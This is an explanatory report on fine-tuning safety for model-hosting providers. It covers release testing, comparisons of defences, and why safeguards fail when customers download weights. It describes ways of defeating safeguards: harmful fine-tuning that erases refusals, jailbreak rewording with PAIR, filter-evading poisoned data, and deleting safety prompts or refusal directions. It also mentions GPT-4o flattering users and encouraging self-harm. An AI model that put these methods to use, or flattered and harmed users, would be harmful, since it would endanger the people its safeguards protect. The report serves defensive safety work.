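Published results can help a provider decide which safeguards to try, but tuned models differ so much that the provider has to test each one before release. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences with SafeTune, a library that runs many repair methods through the same tests. The researchers tuned four small open models for one epoch on up to five harmless subjects, then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Training on code lowered the average by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B but by only 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B.

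### A release procedure

The provider has to test the starting model, the tuned model without safeguards, and the tuned model as served to end users. It has to test each one on harmful requests, borderline requests (harmless ones that sound harmful), and examples of the customer's own task that were not in the training file.

1. Choose the requests and set the pass marks before running anything, so that nobody can adjust the marks to let a model through.
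2. Test the starting model with the customer's system prompt.
3. Test the tuned model without safeguards. The difference from step 2 is what tuning changed.
4. Test the tuned model as served. The requests should go through the live API, with the safety prompt in its real position, the production steering code, the real classifier threshold and the customer's usual sampling settings.
5. Release the model if it passes. If it fails, adjust the safeguards and repeat step 4 with fresh requests, or withhold the model.
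6. Monitor the model while customers use it.
7. Retest after any change to the safety prompt, the steering vector, the classifier or the starting model.

Lyu and colleagues' school mathematics experiment shows why the provider needs to test all three versions. A provider that tested only the served model would have seen a harmful-response rate of 1.08% and missed that an end user who got around the safety prompt would reach a model four times as harmful as the original.

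Testing the model on the customer's task in step 4 catches safeguards that make it much worse at that task. Seth and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors and then tried to repair its weights. One repair at full strength cut the model's score on medical exam questions from about 50% to 20.7% and left its refusal rate at only 13.5%. The same repair at a fifth of the strength raised refusals on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72.0% and left the exam score almost unchanged.

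Many researchers, including Seth and colleagues, use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. But a product that samples tokens at random may refuse a harmful request twice and then answer it on the third attempt, so the provider should send each harmful request several times.

### What a clean test proves

If a served model gives no harmful answers to the 520 requests in AdvBench, its true harmful-response rate on such requests could still be as high as 0.58% at 95% confidence. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − p)^520, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/520.

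The example product in the section on costs received a million requests a month. If one in a thousand is harmful, a failure rate of 0.58% on those 1,000 requests means up to about six harmful answers a month on average. A provider that wants to rule out an average of more than one a month needs to show a rate below 0.1%, which requires about 3,000 harmful test requests without a single failure.

A pass mark of zero harmful answers also fails many good models. All three rules below limit the true rate to 1% at 95% confidence:

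| Harmful answers allowed | Requests needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

With the shortest test, about a quarter of honest customers whose models are ten times safer than required would have to go through an unnecessary repair.

An absolute limit on harmful answers may be the wrong standard, because some starting models would fail it. Llama 3 8B answered 19.2% of one set of BeaverTails questions harmfully before any tuning. If the provider promises only to undo the damage from tuning, it should compare the served model with the starting model on the same requests. To detect a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 4% four times out of five, it needs about 1,100 requests per model.

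Borderline requests need a separate pass mark. Seth and colleagues' set of 1,320 such requests is large enough to measure a false-refusal rate of 5% to within about 1.2 points. A reasonable rule might allow the served model a false-refusal rate up to two points higher than the starting model's, and a score on the customer's task up to one point lower than the unprotected tuned model's. A customer that moderates comments might need a stricter limit on false refusals.

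### Why public test sets overstate safety

These calculations assume that the test requests are a random sample of the harmful requests the product will receive. AdvBench is far from one, because its requests are blunt, whereas a determined end user rewords a request until something works. In *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a protected model gave harmful answers to about 8% of a fixed set of questions but to 27.0% under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The attacks may have started from different questions, which could explain part of the gap. Even without rewording, an end user who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 0.58% chance of a harmful answer, has about a 6% chance of getting at least one.

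Anyone can also download the public sets. A hostile customer could pair all 520 AdvBench requests with refusals in its training file, and the tuned model would probably score very well on AdvBench.

Public test sets can also miss the harm that matters most for a particular product. Seth and colleagues tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to advise on credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, the share of answers that used a protected trait, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

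The same case shows how small private tests can mislead. Seth and colleagues say refusals of the unfair-lending prompts collapsed to zero, but the starting model had refused only 8.3% of them. The percentages in this test are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so it probably had 24 prompts and refusals fell from two to none. The rise in biased answers, from 16 to 23 out of 24, is harder to explain by chance.

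Public test sets often give different results for the same model, so a provider should require a pass on every set rather than rely on an average. After medical tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests, though different judges scored the two sets.

For the final test, the provider needs requests that it has never published or used to choose a steering strength or threshold. It could write new ones for each customer's field, reword them with an automated attack, and replace any it has used to adjust a safeguard.

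### Monitoring and retesting

Reading a random sample of live answers will rarely reveal a problem. If six answers in a million are harmful, a reviewer who reads 10,000 has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one. The provider will find more by reviewing answers to requests that a classifier has flagged, although this misses harmful answers to requests the classifier didn't flag. It can also keep testing the live service with new harmful requests. Twenty a day make about 600 a month, nearly as many as in the longest test in the table above.

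Safeguards need a full retest when the starting model changes, because even their ranking can change. Ham and colleagues tested LDIFS, a training method that keeps the model's internal representations close to their original values. The harmful-response rate with LDIFS was 4.1% on Gemma-2-9B, 17.2% on Llama 3 8B and 71.0% on Qwen3-4B. LDIFS barely helped on Qwen3-4B, where the rate without any defence was 72.2%.

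The provider also has to retest when a customer tunes the same model again. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains that repair after tuning is difficult partly because the provider may not know what damaged the model or whether more tuning will follow.

Retesting gets expensive when a change affects every tuned model. If each model is tested on 628 harmful requests, 1,320 borderline ones and 1,000 from the customer's task, a new safety prompt for 5,000 models would mean generating and judging nearly 15 million answers. A provider could run the full test on a random sample of models and on those that barely passed last time, and send 100 harmful requests to each of the others. If a model gives no harmful answers to those 100 requests, the provider can rule out only harmful-answer rates above about 3%, but the smaller test would still expose a safeguard that has stopped working.

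### Comparisons of defences in the same experiment

*Jailbreak to Protect* gives the most useful comparison for a hosted service, because it varies how much of the customer's file is harmful. Ham and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 records that mixed school mathematics with harmful examples from BeaverTails, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They compared eight existing defences with their own, Buffer-and-Reinforce.

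In this method, the provider first trains an adapter that makes the starting model answer harmful requests, then keeps it attached and frozen while training the customer's own adapter. Because the model already complies, harmful examples produce little error and therefore small weight updates, while the mathematics examples still teach the model. The provider then removes the harmful adapter and merges in another that it has trained to refuse harmful requests.

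The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for four shares of harmful data, and mathematics accuracy when the share was 10%:

| Defence | When it acts | 0% harmful | 10% | 50% | 100% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.0 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| LDIFS | During the job | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 74.1 |
| SafeInstruct | During the job | 7.9 | 19.6 | 66.3 | 74.0 | 69.4 |
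| Lisa | During the job | 14.7 | 29.9 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| Security Vector | During the job | 24.3 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 71.3 |
| AsFT | During the job | 21.1 | 26.7 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 68.4 |
| SafeLoRA | After the job | 20.0 | 26.6 | 41.6 | 53.2 | 73.3 |
| Antidote | After the job | 22.2 | 27.2 | 49.8 | 58.1 | 75.0 |
| Panacea | During and after | 19.9 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | During and after | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 76.6 |

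None of these methods screens data or acts at serving time, but the top row can be used to estimate the effect of screening. A perfect filter would remove every harmful example from the file that contains 10%, lowering the harmful-response rate from 75.2% to about 33.0%. That is still well above the starting model's 19.2%. LDIFS reached 16.4% without a filter, but it failed on Qwen, so a provider could not count on this result.

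SafeInstruct mixes 100 safety examples into the customer's 1,000 records. It was the best of the eight existing defences when the customer's file was harmless, but it was almost useless when the file was entirely harmful. Li and colleagues note that simply mixing in safety examples usually requires a lot of them.

Buffer-and-Reinforce has impressive results, and it adds no time to the customer's training run after the provider spends about 30 minutes preparing the two adapters. But Ham and colleagues tested only models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, and the provider has to guard an adapter that removes refusals from its own model.

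A filter that misses a few harmful examples may be little better than no filter. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) mixed harmful examples into Alpaca and tuned five models without a defence. The average harmful-response rate was 82.4% when 1% of the examples were harmful and 83.1% when 9% were, so a scan that caught eight of every nine harmful examples would have made almost no difference. Their defence pulls the model back toward its original behaviour more strongly when a training example looks risky, and it kept the rate between 1% and 9% for every model and mixture. The harmful training examples may overlap with the test requests, so the undefended rates may be somewhat inflated.

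Nguyen and colleagues also cite Virus, an attack that rewrites harmful examples to get past a filter. *DataShield* (2026) proposes a different kind of filter for honest customers' data. It scores each harmless-looking example by how far it pushes the model along an internal direction associated with compliance. According to the paper, ordinary toxicity filters miss the examples that weaken the model's safety in this way.

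Seth and colleagues compared three kinds of repair on the same tuned models. "Weight arithmetic" adds a stored safety change to the finished model, "constrained training" repeats the customer's job with a safeguard active, and "unlearning" trains the finished model against a collection of harmful content. These are average refusal rates on harmful requests, so higher is better:

| Model and subject | Starting model | Tuned | Weight arithmetic | Constrained training | Unlearning |
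|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Nine of the twelve repaired models refuse more harmful requests than the starting model did. That may be a real improvement, but the comparison does not include false refusals, and a model that refuses 99.1% of harmful requests may also have started refusing harmless ones. Each figure comes from one run.

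SafeTune includes steering methods, but Seth and colleagues left them out of this comparison because steering produces no repaired model. They used steering only in the credit-risk case, after a weight repair. Together, the repair and steering raised refusals of general harmful requests to 97.5% and slightly improved the quality of the loan decisions. Biased answers fell to 83.3%, still well above the 66.7% measured before tuning.

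### Data screening against a serving-time safeguard

No study appears to directly compare data screening with serving-time restoration on text models. The closest is *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026), which tuned three speech-input models on harmless recordings. In the worst case, training on the recordings whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests raised the rate of harmful answers to AdvBench requests from 4.62% to 87.12%.

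Training only on the recordings furthest from harmful content brought the rate close to zero, and so did adding a text system prompt when the model was in use. A provider could therefore have used either one on these models.

This result may not carry over to text. In speech models, the part that processes sound stays frozen during tuning, and Roh and colleagues found the tuned models still recognised harmful requests but had stopped refusing them. A prompt that asks for refusals should work well on such a model. Roh and colleagues believe tuning a text model damages recognition too, although Zhao and colleagues found that text models mostly kept it. The study also covered only harmless data. Selecting the most distant recordings discards some of what the customer wanted the model to learn.

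To settle the question for text, a researcher would need to tune the same models on harmless, partly harmful and disguised harmful data, then compare a filter, a safety prompt, steering and a classifier, separately and together. A provider already has what it needs to run this experiment.

### Which safeguards suit which customers

The table combines these comparisons with the results from earlier sections. Most of the figures come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and rates in different cells come from different tests.

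| Safeguard | Honest customer, harmless data | Careless customer, some harmful data | Hostile customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Ordinary scans do not help. A perfect filter would still leave 33.0%, against 19.2% before tuning. | Helps only if it catches nearly everything: 1% harmful examples did as much damage as 9%. | Stops crude files. Disguised examples got past OpenAI's checks in all eight of Egler and colleagues' attacks. |
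| Safety prompt | Strong on Llama 2 (11.00% to 1.08%), weaker on Mistral (77.25% to 19.00%). The training data must not contain it. | A secret prefix built in during training cut the rate from 72.00% to 10.55%. There is little evidence for a prompt added only at serving. | Weak, because the customer can train the model to ignore it. A secret prefix worked against customers who didn't know it. |
| Steering | Promising: SafetyLock cut the rate from 30.61% to 5.15% on Llama 3 70B. Results vary by model. | Little direct evidence. The internal refusal signal largely survived tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples. | Partial: it lowered the rate by 10 to 20 points on deliberately uncensored models. |
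| Request classifier | HyperSafe averaged 0.0–0.1% on blunt requests. Its effect on borderline requests is unknown. | HyperSafe is untested here. A separate guard model doesn't depend on the tuned model. | OpenAI's moderation tool caught almost no coded requests. Probes that had trained on codes caught 96.8–100%. |
| Output checks | Can catch harmful answers to harmless requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers in Meta's own test and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. | The same, because the checker is independent of the tuning. | Fail if the model answers in code. |

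For honest and careless customers, the best-supported combination is a data scan, a safety prompt that the provider keeps out of the training data, and the test of the served model. The scan is meant to catch harmful data included by accident, and the prompt protects against damage from harmless data. If the model fails the test, the provider can add steering or a weight repair. The provider would then have to rerun the whole test, because a steering strength that suits the tuned model alone may be too high once the safety prompt is also pushing it toward refusal. In Seth and colleagues' medical case, the best repair took 4.3 seconds but left refusals on HarmBench 15 points below their level before tuning.

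The provider can also put a request classifier in front of the prompted model. If the classifier missed 10% of harmful requests and the prompted model alone answered 2% of harmful requests harmfully, the combined rate would be 0.2%, provided that the two failures were independent. They probably are not, because a request disguised well enough to pass the classifier is also more likely to get a harmful answer from the model. If the model answered 20% of the missed requests harmfully, the combined rate would be 2%, no better than with the safety prompt alone. The provider therefore has to measure the combined rate directly instead of multiplying published rates.

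Combining safeguards can also increase false refusals, since two that each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests can together refuse up to 2%. If removing a safeguard does not raise the measured harmful-response rate on new, reworded requests, the provider should leave it out.

No safeguard in the table is enough on its own against a hostile customer who knows how the service works. The provider's best options here are defences that act during training, such as Buffer-and-Reinforce or Safety Anchor, combined with limits on repeated jobs and a classifier that reads activations. Nobody seems to have tested that whole combination against someone trying to break it. A provider can't tell from an upload which kind of customer it has, so it would have to apply the training-stage defence to every job.

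## Why these safeguards fail when customers hold the weights

A provider can apply a safety prompt, steering or a classifier only because the tuned model runs on its own machines. Some services let customers download the tuned model, which gives them control of the prompt template, the serving software and the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that external filters are worth supplying with a downloadable model, but that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

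### What remains after the download

The provider's serving software adds the safety prompt, so the prompt disappears when customers run the model themselves unless their software adds it. The provider can make it the default by writing it into the prompt template, which usually comes in a small file with the weights. A hostile customer would delete it, and even an honest one could lose it by accident. For example, Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model* includes sample code that loads a downloaded model and feeds it the words "Space robots are" without any template. A customer who built a product on that code would lose any safety prompt the provider had put in the template.

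Steering disappears in the same way, because an ordinary copy of vLLM runs the weights without adding any vector. The provider could store a constant vector in the weights as a bias term, which a layer adds to its output. But that would bring back the false refusals of constant steering, and a customer could set the term to zero.

The customer does not have to run a request classifier either. HyperSafe's side network would enlarge the download and require extra software, so even honest customers might not run it. Supplying the classifier also gives hostile customers a copy to practise against before they attack the provider's hosted service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar risk, that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in closed models that resemble them.

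A weight repair such as Chhabra and colleagues' edit stays in the downloaded model, but how easily a customer can remove it depends partly on the file format. If the provider stored the edit as an extra column and row in the adapter, the customer could delete them. If the provider merged everything into one set of weights, the customer could tune the model again or erase the refusal direction. An honest customer might also undo the repair unknowingly by tuning the downloaded model on newer data. Chhabra and colleagues tested their repaired models against adversarial prompts and manipulated sampling, but not further tuning, so how long the repair would last is unknown.

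### Training for longer than the defence expected

Researchers have tried to build stronger protection into weights before release, so that harmful tuning fails or ruins the model. *A Few Steps Further* tests what happens when the attacker keeps training. It builds six defences into each of four open models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B), then trains adapters on 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, for three epochs at each of three learning rates. The undefended models get the same training.

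Each run used 3,375 training steps of eight examples. This would take at most about two hours on the GPU assumed in the section on costs, so even the longest attack in the study was cheap.

Harmfulness and capability were measured at 21 points in each run. For harmfulness, a judge scored 1,000 answers from 0 to 1 on how useful each was for the harmful request, and the scores were averaged. Capability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. Across the 72 defended runs, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372.

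That it rose in every run sounds more decisive than it is, because the smallest rise was only 0.022. The results for Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate are more convincing. Its six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. Other models gave more mixed results at the same learning rate:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at the end | Capability before the attack | Capability at the end |
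|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on the Llama-2 model succeeded completely, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. On Zephyr, VAA withstood the attack at every learning rate, but it had already greatly reduced the model's capability, which was 0.664 without the defence. With VAA, the attacked Qwen3 model scored about as well as guessing, which would also count as a successful defence.

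The paper does not report the step at which each defence failed. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch (1,125 steps), during the same part of training as in the undefended model, so the defence barely delayed the attack in those runs.

The researchers' explanation is that every defence protects against a limited model of the attacker. Booster and CTRAP, for example, minimise a loss of the form

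L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

where θ is the released weights, L_align rewards refusals and ordinary usefulness, θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack, and R penalises a bad outcome at θ′. Booster penalises progress toward harmful answers, while CTRAP trains the attacked model to break down on ordinary dialogue. The simulated attack in both is a single training step, but the real one ran for 3,375. Vaccine and VAA train refusals to withstand small changes to the activations or weights, and a longer attack can move the model further than that. After release, nobody enforces the protection while the attacker trains.

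This explanation fits the curves, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the researchers did not measure when each model left the region that its defence covered. They also ran each attack with only one random seed and one harmful dataset, and had to adapt one defence that was designed for another purpose. They did not test any defences that try to remove harmful information from the model's activations. According to the paper, earlier researchers had already overturned the claims for one of these, RepNoise, by changing details such as the random seed or the prompt template.

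A hosted provider can keep protecting the model during the customer's training. For instance, one stage of Antibody reweights the customer's examples during tuning. *A Few Steps Further* leaves this stage out because nobody can impose it on someone who trains at home. Safety Anchor's penalty has the same limitation. The customer could download a model the provider tuned with the penalty, then continue training without it.

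Developers can also keep harmful material out of the model's original training data, leaving less for an attacker to recover. Casper and colleagues judge that this makes safeguards more durable when developers filter out whole scientific fields, but not when they filter to influence simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering therefore offers little to a provider that wants lasting refusals. The result for scientific knowledge is also disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that changing how an unfiltered model's parameters were set up could reproduce a filtered model's apparent resistance with few resources.

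### Services that hand over the tuned weights

Together AI, Fireworks AI, Thinking Machines (*Manage Checkpoints*), and Google Cloud (*Tune an open model*) document ways for customers to export tuned weights. By contrast, *Checkpoints* describes a tuned checkpoint as ready to use through OpenAI's API, and AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model* describes importing tuned Nova weights into Bedrock from storage that Amazon manages.

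| Service | What the customer can take away |
|---|---|
| Together AI | The merged model, the adapter alone, or a checkpoint from partway through training |
| Fireworks AI | The model's files, through download links |
| Thinking Machines (Tinker) | The weights, which the customer can merge, serve as an adapter or publish on Hugging Face |
| Google Cloud, open models | The tuned model, saved in the customer's own storage |
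| Google Cloud, Gemini | No documented output folder |
| OpenAI | An identifier for use through the API |
| Amazon (Nova) | A custom model in Bedrock |

An older version of Google's guide said that customers could deploy the exported model elsewhere. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the reference for its tuning interface, requires an output folder for open-source models and offers none for other models. Amazon's pages are less explicit, but Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, also found no export mechanism in AWS's documentation for Nova Forge, Amazon's more extensive customisation service.

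A customer who downloads only the adapter has as much control as one who downloads the merged model, because the starting model is available from its publisher. An adapter for a closed model would be useless on its own. Customers may also leave the host for ordinary reasons, such as cost. Together AI bills a dedicated endpoint by the minute even when it is idle, so a business with light traffic might save money by running the model itself.

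A provider that allows downloads should base its release decision on tests of the weights alone, in each form it offers, because the customer may run the tuned model without the safety prompt or classifier. If the provider repairs the final model but also offers checkpoints from partway through training, it must repair and test those too.

Other customers leave the tuned model on the provider's servers but could have tuned it elsewhere because its weights are public. Microsoft, for example, tunes Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b. Serving-time safeguards work normally on these models because Microsoft runs them. They also work when the host can't screen the training data. Microsoft lets customers import tuned versions of models such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2, and a host that never saw the training file can still add a safety prompt or check requests.

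### Reducing misuse or moving it

Strict safeguards on such a service may only move a hostile customer to another service, with no loss in quality because the same starting model is available there. Many hostile customers would not need to tune a model at all. Casper and colleagues report that people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Open models also have no central monitoring, so a provider that drives a hostile customer away can no longer see what that customer asks for.

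The case for strict safeguards is that they would stop some people, because leaving a hosted service to run an open-weight model takes effort. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Someone who can upload a file and call an API may not know how to rent GPUs and run a 70-billion-parameter model, which needs about 140 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter.

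If a provider turned away 100 hostile customers and 80 of them succeeded elsewhere, it would have prevented 20 cases of misuse. Nobody seems to have measured the share who succeed elsewhere, and it probably depends on the model. A customer who cannot abuse a closed model has to use an open one instead, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind. Strict safeguards are therefore easier to justify on a service that tunes its own closed models. On a service that tunes open models, false refusals and rejected files are certain to burden honest customers, while the reduction in misuse is doubtful.

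*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the same idea to argue against restricting open weights. It points out that the 2023 attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API as well as on Llama 2, so restricting weights would leave the weakness in place. That is true, but a company that keeps the weights can still add safeguards. OpenAI could have added one to the tuned GPT-3.5 models the next day, while Meta could not have added one to copies of Llama 2 on other people's machines.

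Safeguards help well-meaning customers regardless of what hostile customers do. If a company tunes a model to tutor children, a safeguard that restores the model's refusals protects those children even if every hostile customer moves to a competitor. A provider can measure this benefit with the tests it already runs on each tuned model, but it can only guess how much misuse it has prevented. The benefit is enough to justify a safeguard that uses few resources and causes few false refusals, even on an open model.

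Honest customers who download the model can keep most of the safeguards' benefit if the provider makes that easy. The provider could repair the weights before packaging them, put the safety prompt in the template, include a working example that uses the template, and publish test results with and without the prompt. Customers would then have to remove the protection deliberately.

### After someone finds a failure

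Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published and which people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. A tuning service that allows downloads falls between these cases:

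| Response | Hosted service that keeps the weights | Tuning service that allows downloads | Publisher of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt, steering or classifier | Takes effect on the next request | Only for models it still serves | Can only recommend it |
| Repair the weights | Replaces the tuned model for all its users | Customers must install a new download | Users must install a new version |
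| Withdraw the model | Stops all use | Stops serving and downloads, but copies remain | Stops its own downloads, but copies remain |
| Find the people affected | Accounts and request logs | The accounts that downloaded the model | Little beyond download counts |

The tuning service can email customers who downloaded a faulty model and send them a repaired one, which honest customers would probably install. But the service cannot tell who has run the faulty model since, particularly if a customer has published the weights. Suspending accounts or limiting new jobs doesn't affect a model that has already been downloaded.

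A downloaded model does have one advantage for honest customers, which is that the provider cannot change it. Customers can choose a version, test it once and use it for years, though any faults they don't hear about will remain.

A publisher cannot take back released weights, so it has to find failures beforehand. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release and advises developers to consider the many variants others may make from a model. It lists further changes to test, including steering, pruning, merging with other models and distillation, and says that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range. *TamperBench* (2026) tests models with several of these attacks, including hidden triggers and the removal of refusal directions.

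Running such tests on every customer's model would be expensive, and the service would learn little from them when the starting model is public, since anyone can attack that model directly. A cheaper precaution would be to adapt Casper and colleagues' suggestion that developers release models in stages. The service could run a newly tuned model on its own servers for a few weeks, with its usual safeguards and monitoring, and allow the download only if no serious problems appeared.
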